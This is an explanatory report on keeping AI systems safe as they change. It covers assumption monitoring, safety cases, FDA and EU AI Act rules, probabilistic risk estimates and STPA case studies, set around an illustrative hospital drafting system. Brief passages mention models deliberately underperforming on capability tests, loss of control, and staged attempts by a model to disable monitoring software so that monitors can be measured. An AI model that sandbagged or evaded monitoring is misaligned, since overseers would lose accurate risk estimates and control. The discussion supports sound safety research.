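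Other assumptions are about people. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, although TCAS had told the pilots how to avoid each other. The system's designers had assumed that pilots would obey TCAS even if an air traffic controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train them to do so. Safety also depended on having two controllers on duty. The airline involved had long neglected the training, and the control centre had been breaking the staffing rule at night for some time. Anyone assigned to check the training and staffing could have found these problems before the collision.

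For each assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, the analyst records how and when someone will check it and what they will do if it has failed. Leveson distinguishes two kinds of action to plan. Shaping actions protect the assumption, as when an interlock forces operators to do two steps in the right order, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. The analyst also sets signposts, foreseeable changes that will trigger a review, such as new construction beside a plant.

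The response to an indicator has to be ready beforehand because people tend to explain away bad news. Two years before the Bhopal gas leak, an audit reported most of the practices that led to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure they were corrected. When the plant turned off its refrigeration unit, somebody also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, which removed the early warning. Leveson therefore suggests giving responsibility for an indicator to people outside the project, who are under less pressure to keep the project running.

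### Three assumptions at the hospital

The illustrative hospital could begin with these:

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians read every draft to the end | They miss errors planted in the last paragraph of 50 drafts, in the first week after each update | They catch fewer than 45 | Patient safety officer |
| Clinicians know what kinds of mistake the model makes | Specialists find unfamiliar kinds of mistake in 300 test drafts, before each update | Two unfamiliar mistakes | Head of clinical computing |
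| Staff can answer urgent messages without drafts | Replies are slow during a monthly two-hour drill with the model turned off | Any urgent message waits more than an hour | Head of nursing |

The software would have to stop planted errors from reaching patients. To protect the first assumption, the hospital could limit how many drafts each clinician receives. In case it fails, managers could agree in advance that a second clinician will then read all replies about medicines until the catch rate recovers. For the second assumption, the hospital could use its contract to obtain early access to each new model, and keep the old one ready to restore. For the third, every clinician could write replies unaided for one session a week, and the hospital could keep extra staff on call.

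A threshold has to balance false alarms against missed warnings. If clinicians catch 95 per cent of such errors, they will still catch fewer than 45 out of 50 by chance about once in 26 updates, or once in three years. If their true rate has fallen to 80 per cent, the test will detect the drop about 19 times in 20. Testing only once a quarter would leave at least half of the models untested.

Some evidence suggests that analysts can find useful signs this way. Leveson describes how Dokas and colleagues extended STPA with a search for early warning signs and tried it at a drinking water treatment plant. They found 43 signs, only six of which the staff were already using. The plant judged 14 of the signs important enough to add to its safety management system. Experienced staff therefore learned something they found useful from the search, but this doesn't show that the signs predicted or prevented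 any accidents.

Leveson responds to the objection that no organisation can monitor every assumption by arguing that engineers already consider most of them during design and only need to write them down. An early version of her approach produced a list of 250 risks in NASA's management of the shuttle, but shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of them without continual checks. She found that documenting the assumptions behind TCAS took a reasonable amount of effort, but acknowledges that this is only anecdotal evidence.

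### Keeping a safety case alive

Many industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A list of indicators doesn't provide that argument. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965. In one common format, a claim such as "clinicians catch dangerous drafts" comes with evidence, such as the planted-error test, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

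Engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case merely confirms a decision already made. They think that work on safety cases for the most capable AI models has focused too much on the decision to deploy.

In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for such models. They linked the claims in a safety case to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, so that developers could partly automate revisions to the case as the system changed. They demonstrated the idea on an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

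Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published a reusable pattern for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. For the hospital, the argument would have four parts:

- The supplier followed an agreed procedure for the update and can restore the old model.
- On safety tests, the new model is not significantly worse than the one it replaces.
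- Live indicators, such as the share of planted errors that clinicians catch, stay within limits that the hospital set beforehand.
- A dated record shows who checked the evidence and approved the update.

A worse model can pass the second part, especially when the hospital collects little data. Suppose specialists check 200 drafts from each model and find dangerous errors in four of the old model's and eight of the new one's. The observed error rate has doubled, from 2 to 4 per cent, but the difference is not statistically significant by a standard test, so the new model would pass.

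A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring evidence that the new model is not worse by more than a chosen margin. Lee and colleagues use one in another of their patterns, for systems whose answers nobody can mark as definitely right or wrong. A non-inferiority test needs far more data. If both models have a true error rate of 2 per cent and the margin is one percentage point, the hospital would need to check about 2,400 drafts from each to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the new model, at the usual level of confidence. At three minutes a draft, that is 120 hours of a clinician's time for each new model.

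Comparing each version only with the last one also allows a slow decline in accuracy. If each of nine updates raised the error rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate would rise from 2 to 4.7 per cent in about a year, though no single update would look alarming. The hospital could prevent this decline, which resembles drift, by also comparing every new model with the first one it approved.

Lee and colleagues do not test this pattern. Their case study, an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, uses a different one. They acknowledge that live data could overwhelm the people who maintain a safety case, and that its arguments are hard to update automatically. They also point out that a supplier may change a model without telling the organisations that use it, in which case the hospital's safety case would describe a model the hospital no longer has.

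### Reopening only what has changed

A safety case can state what would make it invalid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends listing the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update or a jump in ability. It also recommends stating the model version and setting to which the case applies. The hospital could simply write "valid for the September model, for replies that a clinician approves, at up to 40 messages per clinician a day". If managers then assigned each clinician 120 messages a day, anyone could see that the case no longer applied.

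*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes how engineers working on autonomous systems could then limit the repair. While writing the assurance case, they mark the claims that rely on monitoring or on evidence still to come. After an update or a persistent alert, they gather the changes, monitoring logs and incident reports, and reopen the marked claims. They rank the doubtful ones by how critical they are to safety and how much new evidence would cost, and decide whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. This narrower analysis could reduce the hospital's eight weeks to two.

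For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) takes the stricter position that a system in use should always have a valid safety argument. The hospital could meet that standard only if it could refuse to install a model until its analyst had finished the analysis. If the analysis took two weeks, the hospital would start using each model two weeks after release. If it took eight weeks and there was only one analyst, the hospital would have to skip some models. In the meantime it would keep using an old model that might have known faults, so waiting isn't always safer.

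### Permission in advance

Regulators have a similar problem, since they normally approve a product as it is on a particular date. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, observes that the American and European approval processes were both designed for products that don't change.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA suggested an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and can make them without applying again if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device.

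FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the FDA's August 2025 version, which has the same title, keeps them:

- A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and installing each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the testing will control the risks.

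Test data should be independent of training data and generally come from different sites. If a new version does not meet its pass marks, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer record the result and not install that version. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new authorisation, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose other approaches.

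Some of the plan's requirements would fill gaps in the hospital's control structure. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users what has changed and how well the current version performs, which the hospital's clinicians are not told. Many new devices reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the law requires the new device to be compared with the version from before any changes under that plan, which guards against gradual decline.

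None of this applies to the hospital unless its drafting system is a medical device. It might be one, because it drafts advice about medicines and symptoms. Software that only rearranged appointments probably would not be. American law excludes some software that supports a health professional's judgement, if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The supplier could argue that clinicians check every draft, but this would be less convincing if the clinicians had only a minute for each one and could not see what the model had relied on.

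If the system is a device, replacing the model would probably count as a significant change, because a new model can give different advice to the same patient. The supplier would then need either a new authorisation every six weeks or a plan that covered the replacements. A plan to "install the latest model" is unlikely to be enough, since the FDA has to assess each change in the plan and nobody can yet describe the next model in detail. A plan might work better if it kept the task and the access to patients' files the same and put each new model through a fixed set of tests.

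The FDA has not decided how to treat such replacements. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper covers cases where a device maker has built on another company's model and that company updates it. The options range from having the device maker document the change to requiring FDA authorisation before it takes effect, and include change control plans. The FDA also asked how device makers should detect such updates, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. Comments closed on 19 October, and the paper does not change existing policy.

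Another AI model could speed up testing by grading the drafts, which would make frequent replacements easier to manage. An AI judge could mark 2,400 drafts in much less than 120 hours, but it might miss the same kinds of error that the drafting model makes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating AI judges, and that the discussion paper does not specify what evidence is needed for a change that a judge has selected. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such change, but acknowledges that nobody has tested how practical this would be.

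### When a change makes a new system

The European Union's AI Act puts its main safety duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Providers must manage risk continuously throughout the system's life, with regular reviews and updates. They must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, along with data gathered after the system goes on sale. The Act sets no interval between reviews, so an annual review might satisfy a regulator for a stable product but would be hard to defend for one that changes every six weeks.

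The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes the Act's approach to change as combining requirements set in advance, monitoring after deployment and renewed duties after a substantial modification.

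The duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), under a 2026 amendment the duties to declare a system's accuracy and keep its performance consistent will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The continuous risk management duty belongs to the same group of requirements.

The hospital's system would probably be high-risk if it needed outside assessment under Europe's medical device rules, as most software that informs treatment does. Whether replacing the model would then be a substantial modification depends largely on the supplier's paperwork. If the original assessment described the six-weekly replacements, their limits and the tests each model must pass, the supplier would have a good argument that a replacement within those limits was planned. A model that made more errors than the supplier had declared, or that began to order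 blood tests, would fall outside those limits. The exemption for systems that continue to learn may not cover these replacements, because the supplier installs a new model instead of letting the old one learn.

The declared level of accuracy is difficult to interpret when the model keeps changing. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a paper on models that developers retrain for particular tasks, argues that the figure should describe the process that produces each version, because a test of one version does not describe the next. Assessing the process would require a lot of evidence. If the hospital's supplier replaced the model nine times in a year and every replacement met the standard, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 28 per cent of replacements would fail, even assuming that the process stayed the same.

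The hospital could also become responsible for the system. Under the Act, anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must, where relevant, tell them about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail. The hospital could take on the provider's duties, including continuous risk management, if it replaced the supplier's model with another, or rewrote the standing instructions so that the system did something the supplier had never assessed. Correcting drafts would not have this effect.

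## Can a hazard with no history be given a probability?

A declared level of accuracy describes how often a model makes mistakes. The hospital also needs to know how often those mistakes will hurt someone, and how badly. The traditional definition of risk, from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), covers both. Risk is a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. For the illustrative hospital, part of the set might look like this, with invented figures:

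| Scenario | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A reply includes another patient's appointment details | 10 times a year | $2,000 |
| Wrong advice puts a patient in intensive care | Once in 2 years | $100,000 |
| The software sends thousands of medical files to strangers | Once in 1,000 years | $50 million |

If the hospital multiplies across each row and adds the results, it gets an expected loss of $120,000 a year. Engineers often state risk as money per year, according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. But the last two rows each contribute $50,000 to the total, even though the hospital could absorb a loss of $100,000 and might not survive one of $50 million. Kaplan and Garrick kept the scenarios in a list and also added up the likelihoods of all losses of at least a given size, which shows how often to expect one. They extended the definition to cover uncertainty about the figures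 and about whether the list is complete, both of which are serious problems with AI.

### Multiplying along a chain

A hospital has no past cases from which to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates it from the probabilities of the steps that would lead to the accident, since these steps are usually more common and easier to measure. Rasmussen's analytical strategy for nuclear power depends on this calculation.

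Suppose the hospital's model puts a dangerous error in 1 draft in 200. An automatic filter misses 1 in 10 of these errors, and clinicians miss 1 in 10. Of the patients who receive such a reply, 1 in 5 follow it and suffer a serious injury. The product is 1/200 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 100,000 replies. At 10,000 replies every six weeks, the hospital should expect slightly less than one serious injury a year.

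This is correct only if each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The clinicians' figure has to be the share they miss of the errors that have already got past the filter. Suppose nine dangerous errors in ten are easy to spot, and each safeguard misses 5 per cent of them. The rest are fluent and plausible, and each safeguard misses 55 per cent of those. Each safeguard still misses 10 per cent overall, but they tend to miss the same errors:

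| Number of safeguards | Errors that pass, if safeguards are independent | Errors that pass in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The hospital should expect nearly three serious injuries a year with two safeguards. With three safeguards, simple multiplication gives an estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 17.

In this example, clinicians miss about a third of the errors that the filter lets through. The hospital could find this rate by running its planted errors through the filter first and testing clinicians only on the ones that get through.

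An analyst can also represent a shared cause explicitly in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events affect the probabilities of which others. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) base their estimates on tests of what a model can do. If the testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on those tests will be too low. They identify this as a shared cause that could outweigh everything else in an assessment of AI.

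### What 3,000 clean uses show

The hospital can check the whole chain at once by counting replies that did no harm. If each reply has a chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* replies are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the exact 95 per cent upper limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The rule of three approximates this limit as about 3/*n*.

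After 3,000 harmless replies, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 1 in 1,000. The hospital cannot claim a much lower limit, because if the true rate were 1 in 2,000, it would still have a 22 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 replies.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule can also be applied to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 60 of the hospital's 3,000 replies went to patients on warfarin, the record supports an upper limit no lower than about 1 in 20 for those patients.

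A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if nobody looked carefully for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check any claim that a treatment caused no serious harm by asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the hospital hears about only one injury in ten, its 3,000 replies support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the injury rate.

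The rule assumes a constant rate, and an update can change the rate. If the hospital knows nothing about how the new model relates to the old one, it has to restart its count of clean uses from zero. More often the two models have a lot in common, so the old record is still some evidence about the new model, but the hospital has to judge how much weight to give it.

Suppose the old model harmed 1 patient in 1,000. The hospital thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the new model has the same rate, and a 5 per cent chance that the update introduced a fault that harms 1 patient in 50. The expected rate is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500, roughly double the old rate.

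The hospital could rule out such a large fault fairly quickly. If specialists checked 150 of the new model's replies before any reached patients and found none harmful, the chance of the fault would fall, by Bayes' theorem, from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The same check would probably miss a fault that harmed 1 patient in 500.

If the hospital breaks the estimate into steps, some of its evidence will still apply after the model is updated. The new model will have a different error rate, and clinicians may catch a different share of its errors. The update is less likely to change how often patients follow the advice they receive, so the hospital can keep that figure and remeasure the other two.

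### Searching for hazards by the properties of a system

Analysts have to identify scenarios before they can multiply probabilities. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that AI companies could use. They most strongly recommended classifying risks, collecting experts' forecasts in structured rounds, and ranking risks by likelihood and consequence. They thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, because such risks involve economic and political events as well as component failures.

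*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trees but adds a wider search and a way to follow harm through society. The search covers four kinds of "aspect" of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools, access and settings available to it), and the parts of society or nature it could affect.

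The assessor imagines one aspect at a time at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, for instance that the hospital's model can send replies itself. The assessor then looks for harm from competence, when the system succeeds at something people do not want, and from incompetence, when it fails at something they do want. A model that persuades anxious patients not to call an ambulance might be very competent at reassurance and incompetent at recognising a heart attack. Finally, the assessor considers pairs of aspects, since access to patients' files and the ability to persuade could be more dangerous together.

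For each hazard, the assessor traces the path between the system and the eventual harm, working from both ends. A list of "propagation operators" describes how risks spread or grow along the way. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses. The small harms add up, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors adapt their practice to the system, until one group of patients has worse health across a region or country. An assessor who looked only at the diagnostic model would probably have recorded a minor error.

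The assessor estimates the likelihood of each path from its steps. For misuse, the assessor might estimate the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, the chance that somebody misuses that ability if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The framework uses broad bands to avoid false precision, with six levels of severity, up to global catastrophe, and nine levels of likelihood. The highest likelihood level covers probabilities from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

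The assessor must also record the evidence, assumptions and uncertainties for each step. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the team keeps the highest estimate that remains. Wisakanto and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major model update.

Broad bands reflect the uncertainty in each estimate, but multiplying the estimates also multiplies the uncertainty. If an assessor knows the probability of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product is known only to within a factor of a thousand. The summary also reports the highest risk level in each group and does not add the scenarios together. A hundred independent scenarios that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance give nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one will happen. A separate table counts the scenarios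 at each level, so a careful reader could notice that the combined risk is higher.

Specialists in high-risk industries reviewed the framework and liked how it breaks scenarios into steps. In 2025 its workbook was still in early user testing, and nobody had compared its estimates with what later happened. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates remain subjective and that different teams may not reproduce them exactly.

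### Putting figures on misuse

Cybercrime already has a history, so analysts can ask how much AI adds to it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Most of the work came from SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks.

For each kind of attack, researchers estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. The researchers first made this estimate for attackers with little or no help from AI. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular tasks on a standard test. A computer drew thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

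Small changes in the factors of such a model compound, and so do errors in estimating them. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine kinds of attack. This took so long that the researchers used a language model for the other eight, instructing it to answer as five different specialists. For the one attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

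The results suggested that the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage for seven of the nine kinds of attack. For the other two, the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the apparent decrease in expected damage was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and left out some of the worst outcomes, which lowered the average.

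Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so even the estimates without AI are uncertain. The models leave out improvements in defence, which makes the risk look higher, but they probably underestimate rare, enormous losses and do not cover entirely new kinds of attack. The method can still show which factor matters most for a given attack, and where experts disagree.

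### A multiplier for people and organisations

The hospital's chain includes the rate at which clinicians miss errors, which depends on their training, their workload and how well they understand the model. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) argue in *The Missing Variable* that analysts easily overlook such influences because the standard definition of risk has no separate term for them. They propose multiplying the scenarios, likelihoods and consequences by a "socio-technical alignment" factor between 0 and 2. A value below 1 means that the technology, the operators and the organisation work well together, which reduces the risk. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, and a higher value increases it.

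The paper's example is a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before the automatic shutdown. Engineers then add software that monitors the AI system and checks its input data. A conventional assessment would normally count this addition as reducing the risk. But if nobody explains the monitor properly, or its output conflicts with the AI system's during a leak, the operators may hesitate, and the station could become more dangerous.

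The example is convincing, but the multiplier is less so. Flehmig and colleagues do not say how to calculate it and acknowledge that they have not validated it. The upper limit of 2 also seems arbitrary. If managers cut the hospital's review time and clinicians began to miss half of all dangerous errors instead of a tenth, the risk would rise fivefold, which is more than the multiplier allows. If an analyst had already measured the clinicians' miss rate, applying the multiplier would also count their poor training twice. It would be simpler to ask how the organisation affects each step and change that step's probability.

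### Loss of control

The strongest objections to these methods concern hazards that have never happened. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes such scenarios as unprecedented by definition, so early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues believe their method could cover loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

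Experts have not agreed on which chain of steps to estimate, and the choice of steps can determine the answer. Suppose two analysts are unsure about every step and give each one a 50 per cent chance. If one divides the scenario into three steps and the other into six, they get 12.5 per cent and 1.6 per cent. In principle, the second analyst should give each smaller step a higher probability, but without data nobody can say how much higher. A capable AI system might also find a path that neither analyst considered.

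Some critics reject the word "risk" for hazards with no history. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that the word implies some knowledge of probability and some control over the future, and that it makes little sense for harms nobody can yet imagine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare fields or allocate resources. It adds that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly. STPA avoids these problems by not assigning probabilities.

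Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear infinite even if its probability were negligible. Multiplying infinite severity by a probability of 1 in 100 gives the same result as multiplying it by 1 in 10,000, so a developer could not tell from the product that a safeguard had made the catastrophe a hundred times less likely.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) agree that analysts cannot assign probabilities to events they have not imagined, but they propose a way to reduce the number of such events. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each one, and the two groups would repeat the process regularly. American insurers already estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks under a government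 programme.

The detail helps underwriters estimate the cost, but it makes the likelihood harder to interpret. An attack in a particular city on a particular day is far less likely than an attack of that general kind. Underwriters would have to decide how many similar catastrophes each story represents. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

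### Which figures can anyone check?

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on an implicit one. Suppose drafting saves the hospital $2 million a year, and its only serious danger is a $50 million data breach. Managers who use the system are acting as if the chance of a breach were below 4 per cent a year, even if they have never discussed it. If they write down "4 per cent", a security specialist can tell them that similar hospitals have a breach every ten years, or about 10 per cent a year.

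Stating a figure also helps because evidence can show that it is wrong. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cybercrime. If no rise appears, the analysts have good reason to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. The check is imperfect even for cybercrime, because AI models and attackers' habits change at the same time and investigators cannot easily tell which caused a trend.

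This argument holds for hazards that produce frequent events, such as wrong doses, misdirected messages and common kinds of fraud. The hospital can predict how many errors clinicians will miss next month and then count them. The argument also holds for some very rare accidents. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure to show directly that an aircraft meets this limit. Because they know how the aircraft works, they can instead test the individual parts and look for causes that might disable several at once.

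The critics are right about hazards whose steps nobody can list or test, which at present includes loss of control as a whole. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 1,000. The chance of thirty years without a loss of control would be 74 per cent if the first expert were right and 97 per cent if the second were, so a record that long would barely help to decide between them. The AI systems would also have changed many times over those years. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that even a rough estimate helps with global catastrophes, since a probability well below 1 per cent can justify precautions. That supports taking precautions, but an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

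Some steps in a loss of control are easier to measure. A developer can stage attempts by a model to disable its monitoring software and count how many go unnoticed. If the monitor misses 1 attempt in 10, the developer has a good reason to improve it, whatever the chance of a real attempt.

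## What happened when teams tried these methods on AI products and clinical AI?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from industries such as aviation, which have employed safety engineers for decades. AI products usually come from software companies without that tradition. In 2022, two groups of researchers asked people working on complex software and AI what they thought of hazard analysis. Other researchers have since analysed particular AI systems, several in medicine.

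### Interest in 2022, but little use

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning: eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for failure modes and effects analysis and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then had about ten minutes per method to react and to discuss how it might work on a system they had assessed.

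They thought STPA and failure modes analysis would both add structure to risk assessments that varied from project to project. They liked that STPA starts with what people stand to lose, and noticed that failure modes analysis has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. But an analyst needs to know where people will use the system, and a large language model may have many uses, or none that its developer has defined. One researcher said it was very difficult even to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA requires in its second step.

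Participants expected their own companies to be a bigger obstacle. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and an ethics analyst said risk work can "inhibit the bottom line". A product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it further.

These were first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering. Nobody analysed a system, and the interviews left too little time to discuss the loss-scenario step, which produces most of STPA's output.

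For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight. They suspected the subject put some people off because describing a known risk can create legal liability. The interviewees said that formal hazard analysis happened mainly in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, fear of blame had discouraged some organisations from looking for hazards at all. Teams that did look kept their results in spreadsheets, which they had to update by hand and which made it hard to trace a hazard to its source. One team usually left its designer out of these discussions because he didn't have "AI in his title".

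One interviewee had invented a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company. The company valued the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that as soon as a team finishes its review, it has to start again. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but both groups of researchers heard about weak incentives and lack of time. The illustrative hospital would have the same difficulty, because drafted replies would save clinicians time from the first day, while the injuries a hazard analysis prevented would be hard to see.

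### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied every step of STPA to three AI systems. The first was a Dutch system that uses linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second, under development in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. The third was the text-to-image software that some artists use to storyboard videos.

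For the sepsis system, Rismani had a published paper and a preliminary meeting with its developers. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image software, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. The team drew three control diagrams for each system and turned what it had learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

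PHASE keeps the steps of STPA and adds to them. Analysts consider a wider range of losses, which for the artists included losses of creativity and diversity. They also consider how a component's role can change with the setting. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis alarm, the alarm in effect controls the doctors, even though its developers describe it as decision support. In the illustrative hospital, a clinician with one minute per message may have little choice but to approve what the model wrote. A diagram that showed the clinician controlling the model would then match the hospital's policy but not what happens in practice.

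PHASE also adds a class of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards. STPA could already represent this as a process model that is no longer accurate. The new class is still useful because it reminds analysts to look for such changes, which they might overlook if they are used to equipment with fixed abilities.

Rismani and colleagues didn't analyse the sepsis model alone, because a doctor who misunderstood an alarm could misdiagnose a baby even if an audit found the model's accuracy acceptable. An analyst can trace the misdiagnosis back through the control diagram to tell whether the problem lay in the training data, the model or the doctor's understanding of the alarm. Different people would have to fix each of these.

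Rismani checked the hazards against published research and with specialists, and the team tested the guideline on students in a graduate course. The study shows that STPA is workable for three very different kinds of AI, but it had no comparison group and did not measure whether the products became safer. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result.

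### Two analyses in medicine

Some radiotherapy machines take X-ray images every few seconds during treatment and adjust the beam to follow a tumour as the patient breathes. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to one such system at a large public hospital that had recently installed two of the machines. Four medical physicists led the analysis, working mainly with two physicists and two radiation therapists from the hospital.

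Their control structure covered the patient's whole course of treatment and contained 21 control actions. From these, they derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 loss scenarios. In one unsafe control action, a therapist loads a treatment plan without entering the patient's own tracking settings. This could happen if the therapist thinks the default settings are suitable, a colleague recorded the patient's settings in the wrong place, or the software went back to the defaults.

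The hospital's staff then rated how interesting each scenario was. A scenario counted as interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to the tracking system, or if it was hard to prevent. The team classed 440 scenarios as uninteresting, many because current practice already dealt with them, and studied the top 61 in detail. Only 27 of the 61 involved control actions directly connected to the tracking system. The other 34 came from elsewhere in the patient's treatment, so an analysis of the new technology alone would have missed them.

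The work led to eight planned actions, including tests of how the settings affect tracking, clearer guidance for therapists and a decision about where to record changes. Hindmarsh and colleagues note that the manufacturer's manual also lists the settings as a remaining risk. This supports the finding, but it also means a careful reader of the manual could have found that risk without STPA.

Rating scenarios by interest made the list manageable, but the ratings reflected what the staff had recently experienced and did not directly measure likelihood or severity. A rare, fatal scenario could have ended up among the 440 if it seemed familiar. The team did not follow patients to see whether the changes reduced harm.

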